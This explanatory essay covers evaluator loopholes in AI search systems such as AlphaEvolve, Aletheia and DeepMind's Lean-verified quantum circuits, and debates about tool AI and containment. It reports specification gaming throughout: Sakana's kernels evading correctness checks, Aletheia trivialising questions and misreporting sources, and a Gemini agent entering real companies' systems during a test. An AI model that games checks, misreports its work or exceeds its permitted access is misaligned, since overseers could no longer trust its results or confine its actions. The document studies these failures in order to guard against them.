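A small invented example shows how a flaw in an evaluator can be harmless in a narrow search and ruinous in a wide one. Suppose a researcher wants the largest number a for which

f(x) = 1 − a·sin²(πnx)

is never negative between x = 0 and x = 1. The search can choose a and the whole number n, which sets how many dips the curve has. Since sin² reaches 1 for every n from 1 upwards, the right answer is a = 1.

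A computer can't try every x, so the researcher's evaluator checks only 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. It accepts f if none of these eleven values is negative, and the score is a:

| n | Where f is lowest | Largest a that passes | True minimum of f |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.25 and 0.75 | 1.106 | −0.106 |
| 10 | 0.05, 0.15, 0.25, … | No limit | No limit |

With n = 1, the lowest point of the curve is on the grid, and the evaluator gives the right answer. With n = 2, the lowest points lie between grid points, and the search can gain about 10% by exploiting those gaps. With n = 10, the sine is zero at all eleven grid points, so f equals 1 at each of them. The search can then pass with a = 1,000, even though f(0.05) is −999.

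If the researcher had fixed n at 1, nobody would have noticed the flaw. A finer grid only postpones the problem, because with 1,001 points, n = 1,000 passes in the same way.

A sound repair uses the fact that the slope of f is never steeper than πna. Every x is within 0.05 of a grid point, so f can fall by at most 0.05πna between that grid point and x. If the evaluator requires f to be at least 0.05πna at every grid point, f can't be negative anywhere. This rule never accepts an invalid answer, but it rejects some valid ones. It allows a up to 0.86 for n = 1 and up to 0.64 for n = 10. With 1,001 grid points, the limit for n = 1 rises to 0.998.

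### AlphaEvolve on 67 problems

Bogdan Georgiev, Javier Gómez-Serrano, Terence Tao and Adam Zsolt Wagner encountered this kind of flaw when they ran AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* reports that AlphaEvolve rediscovered the best known answer in most cases and improved on it in several. The paper also lists problems on which AlphaEvolve fell short.

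"Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale" describes a "cheating phenomenon", in which AlphaEvolve found loopholes in the problem set-up instead of real solutions. The paper attributes this partly to evaluators that checked a condition, such as a function being positive, only at separate points when it had to hold everywhere. Other evaluators relied on answers from cheap LLMs, which were sometimes wrong.

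Tao gave another example on his blog, a problem that asked for a polygon in which every corner has several other corners at exactly the same distance. The first evaluator accepted distances that were equal within a small rounding error. AlphaEvolve placed many of the corners in almost the same spot, so their distances were too close to tell apart. Tao's remedies were exact arithmetic and scores based on the worst case the rounding allows, which is the same idea as the slope rule above.

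Even an evaluator without loopholes can guide the search poorly. Georgiev and colleagues found that AlphaEvolve sometimes settled on trivial solutions, so they had to design the evaluator to avoid them. In a problem about cylinders that all touch one another, they could have counted the touching pairs, but a score based on the distances between cylinders worked better and faster. A count doesn't change when two cylinders move slightly closer, so the search can't use it to detect small improvements.

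In some experiments, AlphaEvolve searched for a program that works for every size of a problem, and each program was scored on many sizes. Its programs generalised better when the researchers showed it the best earlier solutions only for small sizes. They suggest that having less data encourages more fundamental ideas. Limiting what the LLM reads doesn't limit the programs it can write, so the search space stays just as wide.

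A program that works on every size tested may still fail on the next one. For one problem, the team closed this gap completely. A Kakeya set is a set of points that contains a line in every direction, and the aim is to use as few points as possible. In three dimensions, the points come from a p × p × p grid, where p is a prime number and a line that leaves one side of the grid re-enters on the opposite side. AlphaEvolve found a construction with at most

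p³/4 + 7p²/8 − 1/8

points for every prime that leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 4. For p = 5 this is 53 of the 125 points.

The evidence for this formula came in stages:

1. AlphaEvolve's evaluator built the set for many primes and measured its size.
2. Deep Think, a version of Gemini for difficult reasoning, derived the formula and wrote a proof in ordinary mathematical language.
3. The researchers compared the formula with the measured sizes for several primes.
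4. AlphaProof turned the written proof into a Lean proof, which covers all the primes in question.

The last step worked only because the proof was fairly elementary and Mathlib already contained the results it needed. The proof in four dimensions was too difficult for AlphaProof because it involved elliptic curves. There was also no exact formula to compare with the measured sizes, so the mathematicians had to check the proof by hand.

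### The same problem in faster code

Loopholes do more harm when people want to use the code. In February 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI announced a system in which LLMs evolved CUDA kernels, which run calculations on Nvidia's chips. The company reported that many of the kernels ran 10 to 100 times faster than standard code. Other programmers reran some of them and couldn't reproduce the gains. Sakana then acknowledged that its system had found a gap in the evaluation code that let some kernels avoid the correctness check.

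A search that rewards speed can easily exploit a weak correctness check, because the fastest program is one that does no work. AlphaDev's exhaustive tests of its smallest sorting routines would have caught such a program.

### Aletheia and proofs in ordinary language

Aletheia, a DeepMind system for mathematical research, uses an LLM as its evaluator. According to The Decoder's *Deepmind's research AI occasionally solves what humans can't*, it has three parts, all built on Deep Think. One proposes a solution in ordinary language, another checks it for errors, and a third revises it. They repeat these steps until the checker accepts the solution or the system reaches a limit on attempts. Aletheia can also report that it has failed.

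In December 2025 DeepMind ran Aletheia on 700 problems by Erdős that the online catalogue listed as open. The researchers could clearly evaluate 200 of its answers:

| Result | Answers | Share of the 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Fundamentally wrong | 137 | 68.5% |
| Correct, but for a trivial reading of the question | 50 | 25% |
| Correct and an answer to the intended question | 13 | 6.5% |

The 13 useful answers make up less than 2% of the 700 problems. Aletheia scored 95.1% on a set of 30 difficult Olympiad-style problems, so the low rate doesn't mean that it is weak at mathematics. Open problems are much harder than competition questions and often less precisely worded.

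The 137 wrong answers and the 50 trivial ones failed in different ways. Lean's kernel would have rejected any proof with a wrong step, but it can accept a valid proof of a trivial reading. DeepMind's researchers describe the 50 trivial answers as a form of specification gaming. A fixed Lean statement prevents the system from choosing its own reading, although people and translators can still write the wrong one, as AlphaProof Nexus showed.

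The checker failed to stop most of these answers, perhaps partly because it and the solution generator come from the same underlying model and are likely to make some of the same mistakes. KataGo had a similar weakness, since self-play never exposed the ring positions it misjudged.

After the researchers gave Aletheia web search to verify its references, it invented far fewer books and authors. But a search can confirm that a paper exists much more easily than it can confirm what the paper proves, and Aletheia instead sometimes misreported the contents of the real papers it cited.

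### Held-out tests, exact arithmetic and human review

One remedy is to keep some tests out of the search and use them only on the final candidates, as Google did with its scheduling function. In the example with eleven grid points, a held-out check at 0.05, 0.15 and so on would expose the n = 10 solution. It wouldn't expose n = 20, for which the sine is zero on both grids, but the search's score doesn't favor 20 over 10 as long as the second grid isn't used in scoring. But if the researcher keeps rejecting answers and restarting the search, it will eventually produce one that passes on both grids. Held-out tests also don't help if they share the scorer's flaw, such as an inaccurate simulator.

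Exact arithmetic removes rounding errors, but only for properties that a computer can settle in a finite calculation. A program can check every pair of vectors in a cap set, for example, but it can't check every input to a function of a real number unless someone first finds a mathematical argument that reduces the problem to finitely many cases.

Numerical checks are still useful for discarding bad answers. The Decoder describes a second DeepMind paper, on research in physics and computer science, in which the model proposes a formula and writes a program to test it numerically. If the test fails, the model receives the error message and tries again. In a calculation of radiation from cosmic strings, these checks removed over 80% of about 600 candidate solutions early.

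Human reviewers can notice that an answer misses the point of the question, which a test can catch only if someone anticipated that failure. But review is slow, and experts make mistakes too. In the same paper, the model found a serious error in a cryptography preprint that human reviewers had missed. There can also be too many candidates to review easily. DeepMind's mathematicians had to go through 200 of Aletheia's answers to find 13 that were useful.

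### Quantum circuits that nobody can run

Some candidates, such as some quantum circuits, can't be run. A quantum circuit is a list of operations, called gates, that change the information stored in a quantum computer's qubits. Ordinary computers can simulate small circuits, but the work generally doubles with each extra qubit. Today's quantum processors are too small and error-prone to run the circuits scientists most want.

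In October 2026, Anthropic tested quantum circuits that an ordinary computer can still check. The Vanguard USA's *Claude designs leaner quantum circuits in Anthropic study* reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 model wrote circuit designs as Python programs, which an evaluator checked and scored by multiplying the number of qubits by the number of gates. In seven of eight tasks, the designs used fewer qubits and fewer resource-intensive gates than the best published ones. But tests on a sample of inputs can't show that a circuit works on every input. Eurasia Review's *AI Is Rewriting The Quantum Race Before The Hardware Is Ready* reports that one of the designs allows a failure rate of about one in ten thousand for the inputs studied.

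DeepMind replaced most of the tests with proofs. Shirobokov, Jaderberg and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering formally verified quantum programs with AI*, built a Lean library for describing quantum programs, their effects and their costs. The search works as follows:

1. Researchers write a specification in Lean. It states what the circuit must do and how to count its cost, with `sorry` in place of the circuit and the proofs.
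2. Several teams of agents, which are LLMs that can use software tools, look for a circuit and prove that it meets the specification. The agents run on Gemini 4 Carbon.
3. A separate verifier checks each submission in a clean sandbox. It confirms that the agents haven't changed the statements or definitions, that the proofs use only Lean's three standard axioms, and that the proven cost matches the claimed one.
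4. Verified circuits go into a shared wiki, where other teams can build on them. Every four hours the teams also exchange unproven ideas in an online conference.

The verifier has to be separate because the agents can edit any file in their own workspace. They could weaken a theorem, change a definition or add an axiom. The team cites *ImpossibleBench*, a 2025 benchmark that measures this kind of behaviour in LLMs. Its programming tasks have tests that contradict the written instructions, so a model can pass only by ignoring the instructions.

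The score is the number of qubits multiplied by the number of T gates, which are expensive on error-corrected machines:

| Circuit | Earlier cost | New cost | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| The arcsine function, a common subroutine | over 1.08 × 10⁸ | 3.70 × 10⁵ | over 290 times |
| Energy loss of a particle in fusion fuel | 5.42 × 10¹⁵ | 4.59 × 10¹⁴ | 11.8 times |
| A light-driven chemical reaction | 4.98 × 10¹⁵ | 6.06 × 10¹⁴ | 8.2 times |
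| Energy levels of an enzyme that breaks down medicines | 1.09 × 10¹² | 4.37 × 10¹¹ | 2.5 times |

In a fifth task, searching an unsorted list with several queries at once, the new circuits needed up to 2.57 times fewer rounds of queries.

For the arcsine circuit, the agents started with a restricted set of gates that an ordinary computer can test in seconds. That search reduced the cost to 498,168. The agents then switched to Lean and reached 415,200 with gates they could still have tested, and 369,800 with gates they couldn't. Most of the improvement came from the search that used fast tests. The proof made it certain that the circuit works for all 2⁵⁰ combinations of input and output register, and it let the agents search a wider set of gates.

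### Loopholes in the specification

Some flawed submissions contained broken proofs or wrong cost estimates, which the verifier and the other teams caught. Others exploited the specification. For example, agents found a way to lower the official count of Toffoli gates without improving the circuit. The verifier couldn't reject these submissions because their proofs were valid, so the specification had to change.

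The researchers anticipated another loophole in the enzyme task, where the circuit has to estimate an energy to within 1 millihartree (a unit of energy used in chemistry). If the specification had covered only the lowest energy level, a circuit with no gates could have passed by always returning the right number. The actual specification requires the same circuit to work for every level up to 100 millihartrees above the lowest, a range too wide for any single number to be close enough to both ends.

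The fusion circuit uses a shortcut that looks like a loophole but is legitimate. For n electrons at the same point in space, it needs the value 1 − n, and it computes cos(πn/2) instead, which is cheaper:

| Electrons at the point | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Needed: 1 − n | 1 | 0 | −1 | −2 |
| Computed: cos(πn/2) | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |

The two agree for 0, 1 and 2 but differ for larger numbers, much as the function with n = 10 satisfied its condition only at the grid points. Here the larger numbers never arise, because a law of physics, the Pauli exclusion principle, allows at most two electrons at a point. The specification requires correct results only on states that obey this law, and the Lean proof shows that such states never have three electrons at one point. The shortcut is the main reason the circuit needs 12.8 times fewer repeated steps than the earlier design.

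### What Lean proved and what it didn't

A reader who wants to trust the result needs to understand the specification and its definitions, but not the circuit or its proof. *Lean-QuantumAlg* (2026), which presents a similar library from other researchers, divides the work in the same way. For the fusion circuit, the claims have different kinds of support:

| Claim | Support |
|---|---|
| The result is within 0.01 of the exact one for every permitted state | Lean proof |
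| The circuit needs no more than the stated qubits and T gates | Lean proof |
| The earlier design costs 11.8 times as much | The researchers' calculation from published figures |
| The equations describe the fusion fuel well enough | Assumption in the specification |
| Qubits multiplied by T gates reflects the cost on a real machine | A convention that suits some hardware designs better than others |

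The comparisons with earlier designs are the easiest figures to dispute. For the arcsine function, Shirobokov and colleagues say in a footnote that a more recent circuit for one step could make the earlier design up to three times more efficient. The reduction would then be about 100-fold instead of 290-fold. In the chemistry tasks, they did include later improvements to the earlier designs, which made their own gains look smaller.

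A proven circuit also may not be ready to run. The proof for the light-driven reaction shows that suitable settings exist for about 3.3 million rotations, but nobody has calculated them. The earlier design has the same gap.

Infobae's *Google usó agentes de IA para abaratar hasta 11,8 veces un cálculo* (2026) notes that the figures come from Google and that its announcement mentions no independent evaluation. DeepMind published the library, the specifications and the verified solutions, so outsiders can rerun the Lean checks, but they still have to judge whether each specification describes a useful problem.

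In the enzyme task, chemists want to know which of several states of the enzyme with similar energies has the lowest. The specification uses a simplified model with 58 orbitals, the regions that electrons can occupy. The orbitals it leaves out affect the energies by more than the gap between the two closest states, so even a perfect run of the verified circuit wouldn't show which of them has the lower energy.

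## Whether a limited search space makes a system safe

AlphaZero plays chess far better than any person, but it can only output chess moves. Some writers on AI safety have hoped to build much more capable systems that are likewise superhuman at a task and unable to act outside it. Others doubt that such limits would work, or that people would keep them in place. Most of their arguments predate AlphaEvolve, so DeepMind's record offers a partial test of them.

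### Tools and bounded services

In 2012 the charity evaluator GiveWell considered whether to recommend the Singularity Institute, a group concerned with the dangers of very capable AI. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Karnofsky (2012) advised against it, partly because he thought the institute had neglected the difference between a tool and an agent. Both first calculate which action would score highest on some measure, given a fixed set of data. A tool then displays the action, its likely effects and some alternatives, while an agent carries the action out.

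Karnofsky's example of a tool is Google Maps, which scores possible routes by distance and likely traffic and shows the best one. The driver can change the settings or ignore the advice. He argued that nearly all software can run this way and that a generally intelligent system probably could too. Because a tool isn't instructed to bring anything about in the world, he saw no reason to expect it to deceive its user.

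Of the five limits, Karnofsky's proposal imposes only the one on how a system's output affects the world. The system can search as wide a set of candidates as its designer likes, as long as a person decides what to do with the result.

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) restricts the task instead. He describes a future in which general AI consists of many services, such as translation or engineering design, each built for a bounded job. Drexler argues that stronger optimisation for a bounded job can make a system less dangerous, although it is often assumed to do the reverse. Optimising a system for one task can leave it unable to do others, just as a race car can't carry a busload of passengers.

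The argument depends on charging for resources. Suppose designers score a translation system by

quality − λ × computing cost,

where λ is the price they put on computing. An ability to plan car journeys would add to the cost and nothing to the quality, so for any λ above zero the best translator doesn't have it. Drexler adds that a system can't use or pass on information that is missing from its inputs, in training or in use, beyond what it can infer from the rest.

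AlphaZero's chess network can only evaluate chess positions, so the idea that a limited search space makes a system safe fits it well. The idea fits AlphaEvolve badly because its programs come from Gemini, a general-purpose model with many abilities that the task doesn't need. In DeepMind's comparison on Erdős problems, a general LLM with Lean did better than the specialised AlphaProof alone.

Drexler would reply that a system with a narrow task can still have broad knowledge. A translator, for example, may know a great deal about the world and still only translate. But if the model is broad, the limits have to come from what surrounds it, such as the software that accepts its answers and the machines it can access. These limits are weaker than a limited search space when they depend on settings that someone can get wrong.

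### Solutions nobody intended

A wide search can return an answer that scores well but that nobody wants, even if the search has no goal of its own. The philosopher Nick Bostrom made this point against tool AI in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. The essayist Gwern, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, quotes his warning that dangerous "creative" plans appear once the software is capable enough.

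*Tools versus agents*, a post responding to Karnofsky, describes a hypothetical AI that is asked to prevent human suffering. The AI comes up with one plan to cure all diseases and make everyone young and immortal, and another to kill everyone.

A person reading that list would reject the second plan, which is the protection Karnofsky had in mind. That protection is weaker when a plan is too complicated to judge. If a chess program recommends moving a pawn, the full reason may be a tree of billions of positions, and any summary must leave out almost all of it. Gwern cites the researcher Stuart Armstrong's warning that a summary might omit a downside people care about, or present the plan in the most attractive light.

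Whether a tool has a reason to present plans misleadingly depends on how its designers score advice, a distinction that Drexler makes. Suppose a system can recommend one of two plans:

| Plan | Value if carried out | Chance that the user accepts it | Expected value of recommending it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 20% | 2.0 |
| B | 6 | 90% | 5.4 |

If the evaluator measures what happens after the advice is given, it scores B higher, and the search can raise that score further by making the advice more persuasive. An evaluator that measures what would happen if someone carried out the plan scores A higher and doesn't reward manipulation, because persuasiveness doesn't affect the score. Drexler concedes that competition may still favour systems whose messages appeal to people for the wrong reasons.

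DeepMind's experience supports Bostrom's basic claim, since AlphaEvolve exploited rounding errors and Aletheia interpreted questions in ways that made them trivial. This did little damage because the outputs were mathematics and people checked them.

Some answers are also much easier to check than to find, a point Gwern takes from Bostrom's discussion of question-answering AI. Anyone can confirm FunSearch's largest cap set without trusting the program that produced it, but there is no such test for a plan to reform an economy. Human checking is therefore a good safeguard for a proof or a cap set but a much weaker one for advice about complicated systems, and the width of the search has little to do with this difference.

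Program search also causes a problem for Karnofsky's distinction. He suggested, without high confidence, that intelligence involves listing possible actions and scoring them before executing any, so programmers could leave out the execution step. That works for AlphaZero, but AlphaEvolve has to run its candidate programs to score them, so its designers can only choose where the programs run.

Karnofsky considered a related worry, that a tool might need to act to collect data. He answered that it should work from the data it has and explain to people what other data would be useful. Over time, people could let it skip particular reviews that had proved reliable. A sandbox is a version of this arrangement, in which people approve a whole class of experiments in advance.

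### The pressure to remove limits

Even if a limit works, someone may remove it because the system is more useful without it. Gwern gives two reasons to expect this.

There is an economic incentive to drop human review, because a person who approves every decision slows the system down. The incentive grows as the system improves. Suppose a program takes nine hours to produce a plan and a person takes one hour to review it. Dropping the review saves 10% of the time. If the program becomes 100 times faster, it finishes in 5.4 minutes, and dropping the review makes the whole process about 12 times faster.

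People may also stop adding much to a system's decisions. Gwern describes "advanced chess", in which a human and a program play as a team. At first the human chose most of the moves, but by about 2007 human mistakes increasingly decided the games. A reviewer who no longer understands a system's decisions can still approve them, but the approval is weaker evidence that they are sound.

The second reason is that acting helps a system learn. An agent can always choose to only answer questions, so the best possible agent is at least as good as the best possible tool. Gwern notes that this assumes the agent has enough data to learn when not to act.

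If search space B contains everything in search space A, the best candidate in B is at least as good as the best in A, but it may be harder to find. Suppose A has 1,000 candidates, one of them good, and B has a million, ten of them good. A search that tries 1,000 candidates at random, with repeats allowed, has a 63% chance of finding a good one in A and a 1% chance in B. Designers therefore sometimes have a practical reason, apart from safety, to keep a search space narrow.

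AlphaGo Zero became much stronger while still choosing from legal moves, and FunSearch found its largest admissible set after the researchers restricted its search to symmetric sets. Google's scheduling function is allowed to rank only machines that can run the job.

Gwern counts AlphaGo as evidence for his side, because imitating human games only prepared it for the self-play that made it superhuman. That is a fair description of the original AlphaGo. But all of the self-play took place on simulated boards, and the search space stayed the same. Many of his other examples also concern choices inside a computation, such as which data to learn from or how long to work on a problem. A system can benefit from making these choices without gaining any new way to affect the world.

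However, the systems' outputs now take effect with less human review. Nobody approves each of MuZero-RC's compression settings or each job that Google's scheduler assigns. People moved from checking individual decisions to checking the program that makes them. The number of candidates in a search encourages the same shift. A reviewer who spent ten minutes on each of the nearly 6,000 programs in Klarna's run of AlphaEvolve would have needed about 1,000 hours.

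Karnofsky thought that anyone who released a powerful agent in a race for power would be ignoring conventional caution, and that security measures were the right response. Drexler sees weaker incentives to build such agents, because separate services could meet the same demand and are easier to test and combine. He doesn't expect confinement to be enough, however, because he thinks most of the world's AI capacity will always lie outside any one confined system. A single well-contained system therefore can't protect anyone from the others, but others of similar ability will be available to help check it.

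### Width and channel

The searches in DeepMind's line of work differ both in what they can propose and in how directly a proposal takes effect:

| | A person decides what to do with the output | The output takes effect automatically |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow candidate set | AlphaGo's moves in Seoul | MuZero-RC's compression settings |
| Wide candidate set | AlphaProof Nexus's proofs | An LLM agent with access to live systems |

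AlphaProof Nexus can propose far more than MuZero-RC, but a mathematician sees a bad proof before anyone relies on it. This suggests that how a system's output comes to be used often matters more for safety than the size of its search space.

Consider an LLM that writes 5,000 programs, each of which has a one in 10,000 chance of containing a harmful instruction. The chance that at least one of them does is

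1 − (1 − 0.0001)^5,000 ≈ 39%.

If the programs run on a live system, that is also the chance that a harmful instruction runs there. If they run in a sandbox that has a 1% chance of being misconfigured, the figure falls to about 0.4%. This assumes the two faults are independent, which they would not be if the programs probed the sandbox for weaknesses.

An agent on a live system can also use each result to choose its next action, and some actions can't be undone. In AlphaEvolve, the LLM writes a complete program before any of it runs, and afterwards receives only the scores and other output that the evaluator returns. The next candidate can start from a clean environment. This difference shrinks if the evolved program can use the network, since it can then interact with other computers while it runs.

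A narrow search space still limits what a system can do if the restrictions on its outside connections fail. If someone accidentally connected AlphaZero's computer to the internet, its search would still only choose chess moves, but a Python program running on that computer could send requests to other machines. A narrow search space is most valuable as a second barrier, because it works even if someone configured the first one incorrectly.

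Requiring a person to act on a system's output doesn't always limit its effects, as Karnofsky's own example of Google Maps shows. Gwern points out that people ask for directions in order to follow them, so Google Maps changes the traffic it describes. Suppose 1,000 drivers can take a motorway, which always takes 30 minutes, or a side street, which takes 10 minutes plus one minute for every 50 drivers on it. A program that finds the quickest route for each driver will keep recommending the side street until all 1,000 are on it and it takes 30 minutes too. Sending 500 drivers each way would cut the average to 25 minutes. Each recommendation is correct for the driver who receives it, and no driver can see the overall result.

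Drexler also judges risk partly by where a skill can be used. He considers expertise in theorem proving or engineering design less worrying than flexible action in the physical world or among people. One of his examples is XiaoIce, a chatbot whose training rewarded longer conversations and supportive emotional relationships. It could output only chat messages, but it was trained to influence the people who read them.

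### The Gemini test in May 2026

On 18 September 2026 Google confirmed that one of its Gemini models had entered three companies' computer systems in May. According to *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026), the outside testing firm Irregular was running an exercise in which the model had to retrieve information from the software of a fictional company with the same name as a real one. The model had internet access by mistake.

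In each case, the model stopped when it recognised that it had reached a real company. Jha reports in *Another 'rogue' AI incident?* that Heather Adkins, a security executive at Google, said the model had believed the sites were within the test's scope.

The Tribune's *Google’s Gemini breaks out of test environment to hack three external firms* reports that Google didn't make the incident public until The Wall Street Journal asked about it. Google said disclosure wasn't warranted because the model had done no damage and had stopped by itself. Outside observers called the incident a serious failure of containment. According to The Brussels Times (2026), Google doesn't regard it as misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers didn't intend.

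Both views can be right, because the model may have been trying to do what it was told while the environment around it failed. The Brussels Times says that Google detected the incidents in July, while The Tribune says that Irregular alerted Google late that month. In either case, Google learned of them more than a month after they happened.

Other companies had similar trouble with the same tester. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that Anthropic's models broke into real companies on three occasions after Irregular gave them internet access because of what Anthropic called a "misunderstanding". Sabin cites an unnamed source who said the AI companies and Irregular hadn't fully agreed on procedures and safeguards.

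Gemini was acting as an agent in this test. AlphaEvolve and DeepMind's other search systems weren't involved, so the incident isn't evidence that evolved programs escape from sandboxes. The barrier to the internet was missing, so the model didn't have to break through it. The incident does show that experienced organisations can set up an isolated environment wrongly and take weeks to find out. AlphaEvolve's Cloud customers, who build their own environments, could make the same kind of mistake.

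The last safeguard in May was the model's own judgement, which a program in an evolutionary search doesn't have. A short program that sends requests to the wrong address will continue until it finishes or something stops it. However, a program written to pack circles doesn't need to find a company. The agent in this test did, because it was told to obtain information from a named company, and the name pointed to the wrong one.

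### Searches that speed up AI research

A narrow system's most important outputs may include improvements to other systems. Karnofsky argued that self-improving AI needn't be an agent, because people could put a tool through a set number of rounds of improvement and end up with a better tool. Drexler likewise expects automated AI research to speed up progress without any component that acts in the outside world.

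Limiting a system's search space restricts its output, but not what people build with that output. AlphaEvolve's work on Gemini is a modest example. AlphaEvolve could change very little of the training code, but the faster code helps train a whole Gemini model, including any abilities that let the model act as an agent. Drexler acknowledges a version of this problem, which is that the services he describes could help someone create dangerous agents.

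Google DeepMind's safety policy is based on what models can do, however wide or narrow their search spaces are. The September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework lists critical capability levels at which a model could cause severe harm without extra protection. Two concern AI research. A model reaches the first if people have used it to make AI progress substantially faster than in the past, and the second if it can fully automate the work of any Google team focused on improving AI, at roughly the same cost. A 1% saving in training time is far short of either level, but a series of narrow improvements could in principle add up to the first.

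DeepMind researchers discuss the same feedback loop in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025). They think it plausible that automated research could produce better AI, which would then automate more research, leaving people little time to notice and correct problems. They propose training models to behave as intended, and also monitoring them and restricting their access to other systems so that a model can't do serious harm even if its training fails.
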